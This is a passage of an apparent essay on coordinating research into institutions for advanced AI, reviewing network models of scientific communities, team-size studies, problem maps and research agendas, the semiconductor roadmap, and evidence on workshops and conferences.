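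If a few early batches go badly and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may return to the old drug. They then stop collecting data on the new one, so they can't correct the mistake. If each doctor talks to only two others, fewer hear the bad news at once, and someone is likely to keep trying the new drug. Zollman found that the sparser groups took longer to agree but more often agreed on the right drug.

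Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They compared a complete network, where everyone talks to everyone, with a ring, where each person has two neighbours. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per batch, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and vanished by 52.5%. In a batch of 1,000, luck alone typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the original difference between the drugs. When the difference is larger, the doctors soon detect it from the data, so isolation only slows them down.

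The size of the network also matters. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the ring reached the right answer every time and the complete network 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20, and few funders would wait nearly a hundred times as long to gain 0.88 percentage points.

So the danger is confined to small groups with little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Unfortunately, institutional design for advanced AI fits this description. It has few full-time researchers, and they have hardly any results from real use to help them compare, say, two designs for a court for AI agents. I would therefore take the warning more seriously here than in a large experimental science, though the models are far too simple to show how seriously. Doctors in the models choose between two options and learn the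 outcome straight away, while a designer may wait years to find out whether an institution works.

Even where the danger is real, groups can deal with it without talking less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to withhold data in just the situations where data are scarce. Researchers who stubbornly keep testing an unpopular option protect the group equally well, as do stricter standards for how much evidence settles a question. In a related model, where people sometimes try the option that looks worse, the complete network can even do better than the ring. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five influences on a group's accuracy, including its size and the strength of its members' initial beliefs. They found that cutting connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of extra resources.

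The experiments that Zollman reviews mostly fit this picture. When people search together for the best solution to a hard puzzle, limiting what they see of each other's attempts sometimes helps the group, because they try a wider range of solutions. This variety helps little on easy problems. He warns that some ways of preserving variety slow agreement and can split a community into hostile groups.

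### Sharing evidence or sharing verdicts

It also matters whether people share their evidence or only their conclusions. Zollman gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people all say red, and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so the fourth knows of at least as many red marbles as blue ones before considering the next two announcements, and says red. Everyone afterwards reasons in the same way. The group can end up wrong even though they would have got the right answer by showing each other their marbles.

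Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, found a case in which scientists did need to share their opinions. They simulated two groups of eight scientists choosing between the oxygen theory of combustion and its eighteenth-century rival, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. One group measured the gas that burning takes up, for which the theories initially made the same prediction. The other measured the change in mass, for which they initially made opposite predictions. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

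These results are compatible because the people with the marbles announce only a colour, while Hallgren and colleagues' scientists share a graded level of support that reflects all the evidence they have gathered. This suggests that it would be more useful for a design team to share how confident it is in a voting procedure, and which tests led to that confidence, than to share only that it prefers the procedure.

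Copying whatever seems to work also has a less obvious drawback. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which each scientist was a small neural network trying to learn the patterns in an artificial world. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova could also check it against the whole artificial world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, and more so the more complex the world was.

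Copying theories that looked successful improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse. Among the worst quarter, the median error was 114 in the communities that copied most selectively and 168 in those that copied more or less at random. Among the best quarter, it was about 88 for selective copiers, even when they were good at recognising which theories really worked, and 68 for random copiers. The selective copiers' theories had become too similar for anyone to find a much better one.

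Whether this is a bad trade depends on the subject. Physics gains a lot from one brilliant theory and loses little from a hundred poor ones, because people can ignore them. But a government can't ignore a poor court or regulator it has set up. Institutional design may therefore gain more from improving its weakest designs than from finding brilliant ones, especially when the designs are close to use. The search for brilliant designs could be left to teams whose work is still on paper.

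Shared tools can also make teams agree for the wrong reasons. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as researchers adopt the same methods, assumptions and datasets, they become more likely to confirm each other's findings, whether or not the findings hold more generally. AI adds to this problem because, as Törnberg notes, agents that look independent may run on the same underlying model and make the same errors. If five teams each try a design on citizens simulated by the same model, the result is closer to one test than to five. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different model families and recording each reviewer's judgement before they see anyone else's. Human reviewers could also record their judgements this way, which would stop the chain of announcements in the marble example.

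### Data on centralised communities and large teams

Real sciences offer some evidence on concentration, though none comes from institutional design. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes, from 3,363 articles, against LINCS L1000, a large programme of automated experiments. They found that claims from centralised communities, where the same authors appear on many of the papers, held up less often.

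This would have been hard to see in the published record, where 60,159 findings supported the claims and only 4,253 opposed them. The result is evidence that agreement among closely connected researchers can mislead. But the sample contains only about 1.26 findings per claim. A claim needs more than one finding before anyone can check whether its supporters were independent of one another, and at most about a quarter of the claims had that many. The study is also observational, and researchers may cluster around certain drugs for reasons that themselves make the results harder to replicate.

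The evidence on team size is more famous and more disputed. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2019 used 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They scored each work by whether later work cites it alone or together with its sources. The disruption index is

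*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* counts later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *B* counts those that cite both, and *R* counts those that cite only the references. If the numbers are 6, 2 and 2, *D* is 0.4. A score near 1 means that the work displaced what came before, and a score near −1 means that it developed it.

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Large teams take on different topics, which explains part of the difference, but nearly two thirds of it remained when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and adjusted for content.

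Wu and colleagues also found that small teams that acknowledged money from several large government funders were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write what they think reviewers want, or that a funded plan may be hard to abandon, but they can't tell which. If funded plans are hard to abandon, a joint grant programme could lose the benefits of small teams even if it keeps every team small.

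In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the main finding is largely an artefact. Larger teams cite more references, which makes later papers more likely to cite one of them and so lowers *D* regardless of what the paper achieved. Using 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed an index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguished prizewinning papers from ordinary ones much better than *D* did. They do not claim that adding authors causes disruption.

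Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had also led the original study. The three object that most papers cite many obscure references, and that a successful paper scores as disruptive against nearly all of these, even if it mainly builds on one famous predecessor. Of 107 Nobel Prize papers that *D* classes as developing earlier work, the new index classes 106 as disruptive. They also found, in 9.4 million articles, that larger teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental papers when both cited the same number of references (20, 30 or 40).

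That comparison answers only part of the criticism, because it shows that large teams appear more often at the developmental extreme but not that small teams appear more often at the disruptive one. The two sides also disagree about whether *D* depends on the number of references. Huang and Xie found that *D* falls steeply up to about 30 references, while Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend. Until someone explains that difference, the data don't support a rule that small teams are better at original work. The data also describe co-authors, who work together much more closely than separate projects that swap drafts, so at most they are a reason for caution about merging projects.

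### When coordination should pay

The simplest condition for coordination to help is that projects gain more from it than they lose in working time. In the earlier example of 40 projects and 40 problems, assuming that a second project on the same problem adds nothing, perfect coordination covers 40 problems instead of 25.5. It is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes less than 36% of everyone's time. If a second project adds half as much as the first, and each further one half as much as the one before, this limit falls to 21%. It is lower still for projects that already follow each other's work. A public list that takes an hour a month to update easily meets the condition, but a programme of weekly meetings might not.

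Coordination should help most reliably where designs have to work together. Five teams are very unlikely to choose the same format by chance, but they can agree on one without agreeing on anything else. They should do so before others build on their work, but after somebody has tried the format, because sharing a bad format is worse than using two different ones.

Moving teams between approaches is worthwhile only when competition for credit has failed to draw anyone to an approach with a reasonable chance of success. This happens either because the reward for a lone team is slightly too small or because several teams have to start together. A funder who can't identify such an approach probably has no reason to reassign anyone.

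Projects should agree on the best design last, and how long they should wait depends on how quickly evidence arrives. If a week of testing shows a clear difference between two ways of proving someone is human, everyone should see the results immediately and most should adopt the better one. If it would take years to tell which of two constitutions for a society of AI agents is better, the teams should still share their data, but at least one should have the money to keep working on the design most people have given up on.

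## Shared maps of the problems and common research agendas

A public list of who is working on what is one of the easiest forms of coordination. Several groups have also mapped the problems themselves, so that readers can see what nobody is working on. A common research agenda goes further by proposing particular problems for people to take up. Three schemes of this kind appeared in 2026, and they divide the field so differently that a project central to one may not fit into another. Nobody appears to have studied whether any of them changed what a design team did. The best evidence on that question comes from chip manufacturing, where companies kept a shared roadmap for more than twenty years.

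### How a map can change a team's plans

The makers of a map first choose its categories. They can derive them from a theory of what every society needs, which may reveal problems that no one has thought about, or they can group the designs in the existing literature. A map built from the literature will have few empty categories, because its makers only create a category when they find something to put in it.

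Many projects fit in more than one category. Shallow Review's survey of AI safety lists the AI Objectives Institute under both *Aligning what?* and *Aligned to who?*. The latter covers work on whose values should guide AI and has an estimated 5 to 15 full-time staff. Double listing distorts headcounts, as with Full-Stack Alignment, but matters little to a reader looking for collaborators.

The share of a problem map that is empty depends on how finely its makers divide the field. If 20 projects each chose a category at random, they would leave an average of 28% of the categories empty on a map with 16. The same projects would leave 73% empty on a map with 64. A claim that most of a map is empty therefore means little unless readers know who chose the categories and why.

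A real gap gets filled only when a team with the right skills decides it is worth filling and finds the time or money. The team also needs to know that nobody else is about to fill it. A map of published work can't show this, so a useful map has to include planned work, and somebody has to keep asking teams about their plans. It also helps if someone publicly says they want the gap filled. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* promises that the group behind that research agenda will publish requests for proposals as well as its own progress.

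### The AGI Institutions Grid

Of the three schemes, only the Meaning Alignment Institute's AGI Institutions Grid is meant to map institutional designs in general. It grew out of a one-day workshop in Paris. Its rows are scales of interaction, from two parties to the whole world, and its columns are institutional functions, including protocols, preferences, rights and incentives. Each cell is for designs that perform one function at one scale.

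For example, a protocol for two parties might be a standard way for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent to make and accept offers. A protocol for the whole world might be a procedure for governments to report accidents involving AI. A city that wants to learn what its residents care about needs something in the preferences column, several rows below the row for two parties.

This grid makes it easy to notice when a design might work at another scale. A team that has a good method for settling disputes between two agents can look down the column and ask whether it would work for a thousand. The grid is less suited to institutions that do several things at once. A court protects rights, gives people a reason to keep their promises and follows a fixed procedure, so it could go in at least three columns. Splitting it into three entries would hide that changing the procedure may also weaken the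 rights the court protects.

Klingefjord describes the grid as a map of the designs that he and his colleagues think need to exist. An empty cell therefore partly reflects their judgement about what the world will need, and someone with a different forecast could reject that judgement. In his abstract for the Metagov seminar, Klingefjord does not say how many cells hold designs. Even a count would be hard to interpret unless it separated tested designs from those that exist only as a paragraph.

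### The twelve challenges of reverse alignment

The reverse-alignment agenda of Weyl and colleagues starts from the premise that society is unprepared for AI. They wrote it with a 23-member coalition from research, government, industry, philanthropy and civil society, and the help of AI. They expect neglected institutions to fail in three ways. AI may reorganise work faster than people can retrain, so that higher productivity doesn't make most of them better off. It may make text, images and code so easy to produce that people can't check them all. And it may give governments and large organisations new surveillance powers while people's means of appeal stay the same.

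The coalition lists twelve "sociotechnical grand challenges": identification systems, privacy, provenance (knowing where content came from), data value, agentic collaboration, communal sensemaking, democracy, the workplace, law and liberties, research, education, and labour transition. Most of these come with a preferred solution, so the list is closer to a research agenda than to a neutral map of the problems.

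The challenge on data value is typical. Weyl and colleagues want AI companies to pay the people whose work trains their models. A common objection is that working out what each contribution is worth would use up most of the money. They reply that companies already have the necessary figures. The weights a company gives to different sources when it mixes its training data suggest how to divide the payments. Scaling laws, which relate the amount of data to a model's performance, suggest how large the total should be. Organisations like those that collect royalties for musicians could then pay people. But scaling laws usually predict how well a model predicts text, and somebody would still have to decide how many dollars an improvement in prediction is worth.

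At the RadicalxChange event on the agenda, Hines-Pierce tied the challenges together with a theory that institutions take the shape of their era's main technology for processing information. Mass production and central statistics went with hierarchical bureaucracies, and computer networks went with layered standards bodies such as the one that develops internet protocols. On this theory, neural networks call for institutions that learn continuously and give people credit for what they contribute. The pattern is suggestive, but such resemblances are easy to find in hindsight, and an institution's resemblance to a neural network is not a reason to expect it to work better.

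The agenda's breadth makes it useful as a map of the problems but harder to use as a plan. A forum post titled *reverse alignment* argues that work on the building blocks of society will be hard to get right, though more transformative if it succeeds. People at the RadicalxChange event seem to have felt the same difficulty. According to RadicalxChange, they wanted future sessions to go deeply into one topic instead of covering all twelve, and democracy and education were the most popular. They also roughly agreed that cities and states would be easier places to start than national or international bodies. Choosing a topic and a level of government would give a team something it could start on, but the list of twelve leaves both choices open.

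### Sixteen cells for a society of agents

Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation derives the sixteen institutions in *Governance by Design* from four jobs that Parsons thought every lasting society must do: secure resources, set and pursue collective goals, hold its members together, and preserve its values. Each job has four parts of the same kind, which gives sixteen cells. Holding members together, for instance, includes one cell for courts and another for enforcing the rules of membership.

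Dividing each cell into four again gives 64 yes-or-no questions. The four for each cell are, in effect, whether it has the necessary infrastructure, actually operates, works with the other cells, and rests on shared values. Ruan applied them to OpenClaw, an ecosystem of agents that users run independently and that can get new skills from a public registry. More than 770,000 agents had registered on its social network, Moltbook, though only about 12% were active in the period researchers studied.

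OpenClaw scored at most 19%, or about 12 of the 64 questions. Ruan's sensitivity check gave a range of 17% to 30%. The cell for enforcing membership rules got two out of four because it had infrastructure and working mechanisms but no link to other cells and no basis in shared values. Ruan also looked for twelve kinds of exchange, such as money or influence, between the four main groups of institutions and found none working.

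The score is less precise than it looks. No cell passed the questions about links and shared values, which accounts for 32 of the noes, so the score depends on the remaining 32 questions. Someone who thought infrastructure mattered more could write different questions and give the same ecosystem a much higher score. Ruan calls the scheme an organising heuristic, not an empirical claim that evidence could refute, and accepts that other sociological theories would produce other maps.

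Ruan connects the gaps to real failures, including an attack on the registry that involved 1,184 malicious skills and a breach that exposed 1.5 million access tokens. Missing institutions may well have made these failures worse, but attackers also breach banks, which have plenty of institutions. The argument would need evidence from a second ecosystem that scores higher on the checklist and suffers less harm. Ruan also applied the checklist to other infrastructure for agents, including payment and communication protocols, and found the same pattern of gaps. This suggests that OpenClaw is not unusual, though it doesn't show that filling the gaps would prevent attacks.

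The checklist is more convincing as a way to compare existing rules. Ruan applied it to five governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework for AI agents. All five covered quality control and carrying out rules, but none covered investment in the agent economy or how agents pass on their behaviour. A regulator could use these findings without accepting Parsons's theory.

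### The three teams on the three maps

The three imaginary teams whose ideas about identity clashed show how much depends on the choice of map. This is one plausible way to place them:

| Team | AGI Institutions Grid | Twelve challenges | Sixteen cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proof of being human | Protocols or rights, at every scale | Identification systems and privacy | Membership, if at all, because the credential is for people |
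| B: citizens' assembly | Preferences, at the scale of a city | Democracy and communal sensemaking | None, because its members are people |
| C: contracts between agents | Protocols or incentives, between two parties | Agentic collaboration | Courts and enforcement |

Teams B and C are far apart on the grid, and their positions don't show that both depend on Team A. A reader would notice this only if Team A appeared in every row. The grid presents the problem as a set of missing designs, each of which can look like a job for one team.

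The coalition's essay comes closest to describing the conflict. Weyl and colleagues point out that proof of being human gives people access only to what every human is entitled to, so they also need to prove that they belong to a particular city or profession. Team B lacks this proof of membership. Weyl and colleagues also want identity systems that AI agents can use, but they expect trust between agents to grow as it does between people, through small exchanges, track records and introductions. Team C instead wants the name of someone to sue, and the chapter on law won't help it much because it is mostly about keeping governments in check.

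Team C would get another answer from Ruan's scheme, in which agents would have lasting identities on a blockchain and the people behind them would put down a deposit that they could lose. A court that could take the deposit might not need to find the operator. Team B barely appears in the scheme, because human values guide the society of agents from outside it. But if a resident sends an agent to the assembly, humans and agents share an institution that has no obvious place on the map.

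Teams could each find a place for their work on a shared map and still produce designs that clash. To prevent this, the map would need to record what each design assumes, for instance that every participant has a name a court can use. Adding three lines about these assumptions to each entry would help the teams more than improving the map's columns.

### The semiconductor roadmap

Chip makers had the advantage of knowing which parts had to fit together. In November 1992, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US manufacturers, held a workshop for engineers from companies, universities and government to work out what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. Each working group took one part of the process, such as lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. Revised editions followed in 1994 and 1997. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea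 and Taiwan then joined, and the international roadmap came out in full every two years, with updates in between.

Most of the content was in tables. A row might give the smallest feature that a factory had to print, with a value for each future year. Colours showed whether manufacturers had a solution, knew of one that still needed work, or knew of none. Red meant they knew of none, and engineers used the term "red brick wall" for the years when red filled the tables. Anyone looking for a research topic could see which problems were unsolved and when the industry would need an answer.

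The dates mattered because a factory needs new printing machines, chemicals and inspection tools at the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early has nobody to sell to, and one that finishes late holds everyone up. A common date let each supplier invest with more confidence that the others would be ready.

People in the industry credit the roadmap with keeping suppliers on the same schedule and helping to speed up progress in the late 1990s, when new generations of chips began to arrive about every two years instead of every three. The roadmap can't have started the steady doubling of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore described in 1965, 27 years before the first edition. Competition may also explain much of the acceleration, since a company that knew its rivals' target date had a good reason to beat it. There is no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare with, so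 the size of the roadmap's effect is unknown.

The industry also agreed that progress meant putting more components on a chip at a lower cost per component, and everyone could use Moore's observation to estimate roughly how many to expect by when. Institutional design has no comparable measure of progress. Weyl and colleagues note that most of the "smart cities" coalitions of about a decade ago struggled to deliver. They warn that experts from different fields often discover that they disagree about what problem they are solving, what counts as evidence and what success would look like.

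Smaller parts of the field could still agree on measures. Designers of credentials could all report how often a forged identity gets through, how often the system rejects an honest person and how much it reveals about its users. People lost food rations under India Stack, which shows why the rejections matter. Improving one of these measures can worsen another, so they wouldn't produce a single ranking, but they would let Team B see what it gives up by choosing Team A's credential.

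Even a roadmap with an agreed measure could not make companies act. Editions in the 2000s scheduled a move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across for about 2012. Chip makers and toolmakers could not agree on who should pay for the expensive new equipment, and the most advanced factories still use 300-millimetre wafers. By the time the last edition came out in 2016, only a few companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, and the size of a chip's features was no longer an adequate measure of what customers wanted.

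### Old maps, interested authors and sensible gaps

Maps of AI institutions will go out of date faster than the chip makers' tables did. In April 2026, Ruan distinguished engineered groups of agents inside a company, for which existing frameworks seemed broadly adequate, from societies that emerge on the open internet. That July, the OpenAI agents in Törnberg's example developed their own conventions inside one company's evaluation system, so they fit neither description. Adding new projects to the map would not have fixed this, because the categories themselves were wrong.

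People who map the problems tend to include ones that their own work addresses. Ruan's employer, NetX, is building a system on the same scheme. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a set of NetX institutions for each of Parsons's four functions, which yields the same sixteen cells. An empty cell therefore also marks a need for something NetX plans to offer. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the scoring.

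Something milder happened with the twelve challenges, where five of the speakers at the RadicalxChange event had each led the challenge closest to their own work. Melissa Valentine, who studies how organisations are designed, led the workplace challenge, and James Evans, who studies how science works, led the one on research. Asking the people who know a subject best makes sense, but it may also help explain why there is no challenge on international oversight of AI companies, the main subject of the field's third strand.

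A simple way to test a map would be to ask two people from different disciplines, such as a lawyer and an economist, to place the same 30 projects on it independently. If they put most of the projects in the same cells, people who had no part in making the map can probably rely on it. If they disagree about half, the map's gaps may reflect the judgment of the person who filled it in more than the state of the field.

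Some gaps in the grid should not be filled. A single global biometric identity register would fill one cell, but Weyl and colleagues warn that such systems are also tools of surveillance, and only as safe as the state that runs them. Existing contract law may already cover many simple agreements between two agents. Ruan's cell for "kinship and socialisation" covers how agents acquire their behaviour, which AI companies largely determine through training. A few people at the RadicalxChange event questioned whether every problem needs an AI solution, and suggested organising in school districts for fairer electoral boundaries.

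A map's editors could adapt the chip makers' colours to mark each blank cell as unexplored, unnecessary, already covered by another institution, or tried without success. Someone would have to collect this information from the teams, because a team that looks into a problem and decides not to pursue it seldom publishes its reasons, and the next team then spends a few months rediscovering them.

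## Workshops, researcher networks and public debate

Meetings can pass on information that a shared map misses. For example, people who would never publish their reasons for dropping a project will often explain them over lunch. Meetings also make it easier to find a partner, since half an hour's conversation shows whether someone is interested and has time, which a list of names can't. They can expose a disagreement that both sides have avoided in print, and some lead to joint work, such as a paper or a grant application.

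Whether meetings have these effects is better studied than most questions about coordination. Researchers have run a randomised experiment, and a hurricane created a natural one. But this evidence comes from other fields, mainly medicine and political science. Workshops on institutions for advanced AI have produced descriptions and outputs, and there appear to be no measurements of their effects.

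### Workshops in Oxford, Vancouver and Paris

The Collective Intelligence Project and the Cooperative AI Foundation hosted about 25 people in Oxford for two days to discuss how AI could help design better institutions. They came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants sent in ideas beforehand, and the organisers sorted these into six themes: composition, information, representation, simulation, delegation and support. Everyone gave a lightning talk on their idea, with the talks grouped by theme. Small groups then worked on specific proposals and reviewed each other's at the end.

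Some of the ideas became "project cards" on a public website. One was to have AI search for new redistribution policies or corporate structures, and another was to simulate how people would respond to such policies. The two fit together well because the simulations could test policies found by the search. The organisers invited others to submit cards and said they might offer funding, mentorship or collaboration. There appears to be no public record of which cards became projects, so it is hard to tell whether the workshop connected any projects.

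A one-day workshop in July 2025 addressed the broader subject of how to protect human interests once AI surpasses human abilities. It took place in Vancouver at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised it (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed questions such as whether aligning individual AIs with individual people would be enough to solve global coordination problems.

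The workshop had thirteen talks, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, and ten of the recordings last eight minutes or less, which left those speakers little time to defend a position. The most useful talks for other projects may have been two that the organisers scheduled back to back. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that competition over technology can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread. He argued that citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, for instance when only two states compete. Treaty designers can learn more from the two talks together than from either alone, because they suggest that rules that protect citizens when there are two AI powers may fail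 when a third emerges.

Duvenaud wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones. He also worried that the event would suggest experts had the problem under control, though he thought nobody had yet described a plausible path on which human interests survive. The organisers planned a follow-up on culture, economics and governance for December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference in San Diego.

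The Meaning Alignment Institute's workshop in Paris in February 2026, which led to the AGI Institutions Grid, was closer to the Oxford one in size and purpose. Its 25 researchers came from fields including mechanism design, legal theory, behavioural science and climate policy. Klingefjord says the first goal was to find out how far these disciplines agreed on what institutions a world with AGI should have, and on what would count as success for particular designs. The second was to start on the harder questions that any serious proposal will eventually face. Organisers can test agreement most reliably by having everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts.

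The institute says that people called the workshop the highest-impact part of that week's conference. It made this claim while raising money, and participants can enjoy a workshop without changing their plans because of it. Its first workshop had a more tangible result, the position paper with more than 30 authors, which was presented at ICML.

Several organisations have taken part in more than one of these events. GovAI, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Meaning Alignment Institute all had speakers in Vancouver and people in Paris seven months later. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to run the Oxford workshop and was also represented in Paris. Some overlap is inevitable in such a small field, and it helps because people who already know each other's work can start with the difficult parts. But as the same group keeps meeting, each event introduces fewer people who don't already know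 each other.

### Pax Machina

The Meaning Alignment Institute also wants the debate to continue in public between meetings. Its planned online publication, Pax Machina, would pair proposals for institutions with commissioned replies that criticise and extend them. Another researcher would add a short note to each piece explaining why it matters. The institute wants the publication to be by and for about 100 researchers it considers the best in the field. RadicalxChange opened its reverse-alignment agenda more widely, inviting its whole community to suggest how institutions should change.

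The first-year budget is $65,000. A designer would get $30,000 to build the site and do continuing visual work, another $30,000 would pay for pieces and replies from people outside the institute's network, and $5,000 would cover copy-editing for about ten pieces. The three founders would edit the publication at no extra cost. If the ten pieces include the replies, and each proposal gets one reply, the first year would produce five debates at $13,000 each.

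The Meaning Alignment Institute expects that if the publication fails, it will most likely turn into a set of standalone essays for lack of good replies. It is therefore odd that the designer would be paid as much as all the outside authors combined, since a plainer website would leave more money for replies. The institute also worries that its other work will crowd out the editing and that pieces will appear irregularly.

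It describes the worst realistic outcome as a well-edited body of concrete proposals that reaches fewer people than hoped. That outcome would do little to link projects, though it might satisfy a donor who wants more proposals. A better measure of success would be how many authors revise a design after reading a reply. In June 2026 the institute was still collecting pledges on Manifund, a funding platform, which would return the money if the project did not reach its minimum funding. It is unclear whether Pax Machina has reached that minimum or launched.

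### A randomised experiment at Harvard

The best evidence on how meetings create partnerships comes from *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017). The team worked with Harvard Medical School on a competition for up to $800,000 in grants for new clinical uses of medical imaging. Developing these uses requires people who understand the scanners to work with people who understand the diseases. Each application had to include at least one person who had attended one of three evening events in early 2012, which 402 people attended in total.

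Each person attended one of three evenings, where the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four rooms with 28 to 43 people in each. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters that described their research ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. On the posters, participants explained what they wanted to know, why it mattered and what they needed to succeed. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of participants from all three evenings. People in different rooms could therefore still read about each other's ideas and get in touch, so the experiment measured what meeting in the same room added to having the booklet.

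Pairs who shared a room were 75% more likely to later apply for a grant together than pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms (0.28% versus 0.16%). The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 4% to 112%, and in the simplest version of Boudreau and colleagues' analysis the result falls just short of statistical significance.

In absolute terms the effect was small. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about eleven would have done so anyway, which leaves about eight extra partnerships. The 402 participants spent about 600 hours in the rooms, or about 75 hours for each extra partnership. They may have gained other things from the evening, including a better understanding of the technology, but this is a lot of time if the aim is only to match people. Grant money was also available to anyone who found a partner within five weeks, which most workshops on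 institutional design can't offer.

Sharing a room made no detectable difference to whether people from different clinical areas formed partnerships. Of the 19 same-room partnerships, 11 were between people in the same clinical area, such as neurology, compared with 9 of the 33 partnerships between people in different rooms. If institutional design works the same way, a workshop will do more to start collaborations among economists than between economists and lawyers.

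Having written a paper together before raised a pair's chance of applying together by about 12 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room. The researchers found no difference in reviewers' scores between applications from pairs who had shared a room and those from pairs who hadn't.

### Six years later

A grant application takes a few weeks, but an idea from a chance conversation may take years to become a publication. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) therefore followed the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. They knew who had talked to whom because the participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face within about a metre for at least a minute. The badges worked for 306 people, who made up 15,817 pairs.

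On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than other pairs. But joint papers were so rare, at about 0.03 per pair, that the data can't rule out an increase of up to two thirds.

Lane and colleagues emphasise a different result, that talking led to about 1.2 extra joint papers for pairs whose fields partly overlapped and about one fewer for pairs in exactly the same field. They suggest that people with partly overlapping fields can understand each other and still have something to learn, while people in the same field start to see each other as competitors. This would help organisers choose whom to invite, but the evidence is weak. Only 1.9% of the pairs, about 300, had partly overlapping fields, and the uncertainty range for the 1.2 extra papers includes zero.

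The estimates for pairs in the same field are even less plausible. The model implies that those who talked went on to cite each other minus 2.2 times, which is impossible, so the sizes of these effects deserve little weight even if their direction is right. The direction is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the pairs that gained were those from the same clinical area. Lane and colleagues think that common ground matters more for a quick application than for long-term work. The difference could also be due to chance, since both studies divided a small number of partnerships into several groups.

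Some evidence suggests that people learned from each other without becoming co-authors. Librarians attach standard subject keywords to medical papers, and Lane and colleagues counted those that one scientist used only after the meeting but the other had used before it. For pairs with a moderate overlap in research interests, talking raised the share of such keywords from about 4% to 8% of the pair's later total. That is around six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper carries. For design projects, this kind of borrowing could matter more than co-authorship, because Team B can learn what Team A's credential can prove without writing a paper with Team A.

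### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

The Harvard study compared people who were all at a meeting. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) examines what happens when a meeting is cancelled. The organisers of the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans called it off with less than 48 hours' notice as Hurricane Isaac approached. They had already published the programme, which showed who would have been there. The study compared these people with participants in earlier years and in a similar Midwest conference that went ahead, 17,467 academics in all.

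Normally, about 16% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else from the same conference, not counting the co-authors they had presented with. The cancellation reduced that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 76 pairs. The losses were clearest among people at different institutions. They also seemed to fall mainly on people working on the same theme, which suggests that the conference, like the Harvard event, mostly helped people with similar interests. Sharing a room mattered at Harvard, but sharing a session at the conference made no detectable difference. Harvard's poster rounds may explain this, because members of a conference panel have little time to question each other.

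The political scientists whose conference was cancelled did not publish noticeably fewer papers. They seem to have found other co-authors, though perhaps less suitable ones. When people due to attend the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals about five places lower in a ranking of 149. Campos and colleagues think that conferences help people find better partners outside their usual circle. In support of this, the co-authors of people who missed the conference were somewhat more likely to have written with each other. Campos and colleagues found no sign that meeting in person improved papers that co-authors had already begun.

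The cancellation also stopped the job interviews normally held at the conference, which could have affected who worked with whom. Campos and colleagues checked for this effect and found no evidence of it.

Conferences also make work better known. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) studied the same cancellation using 29,142 papers and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. In a field where teams rarely build on each other's designs, this exposure may be as valuable as a new co-author. But a citation can be a passing mention, so it doesn't show that anyone has tested or reused the design.

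### Choosing who talks to whom

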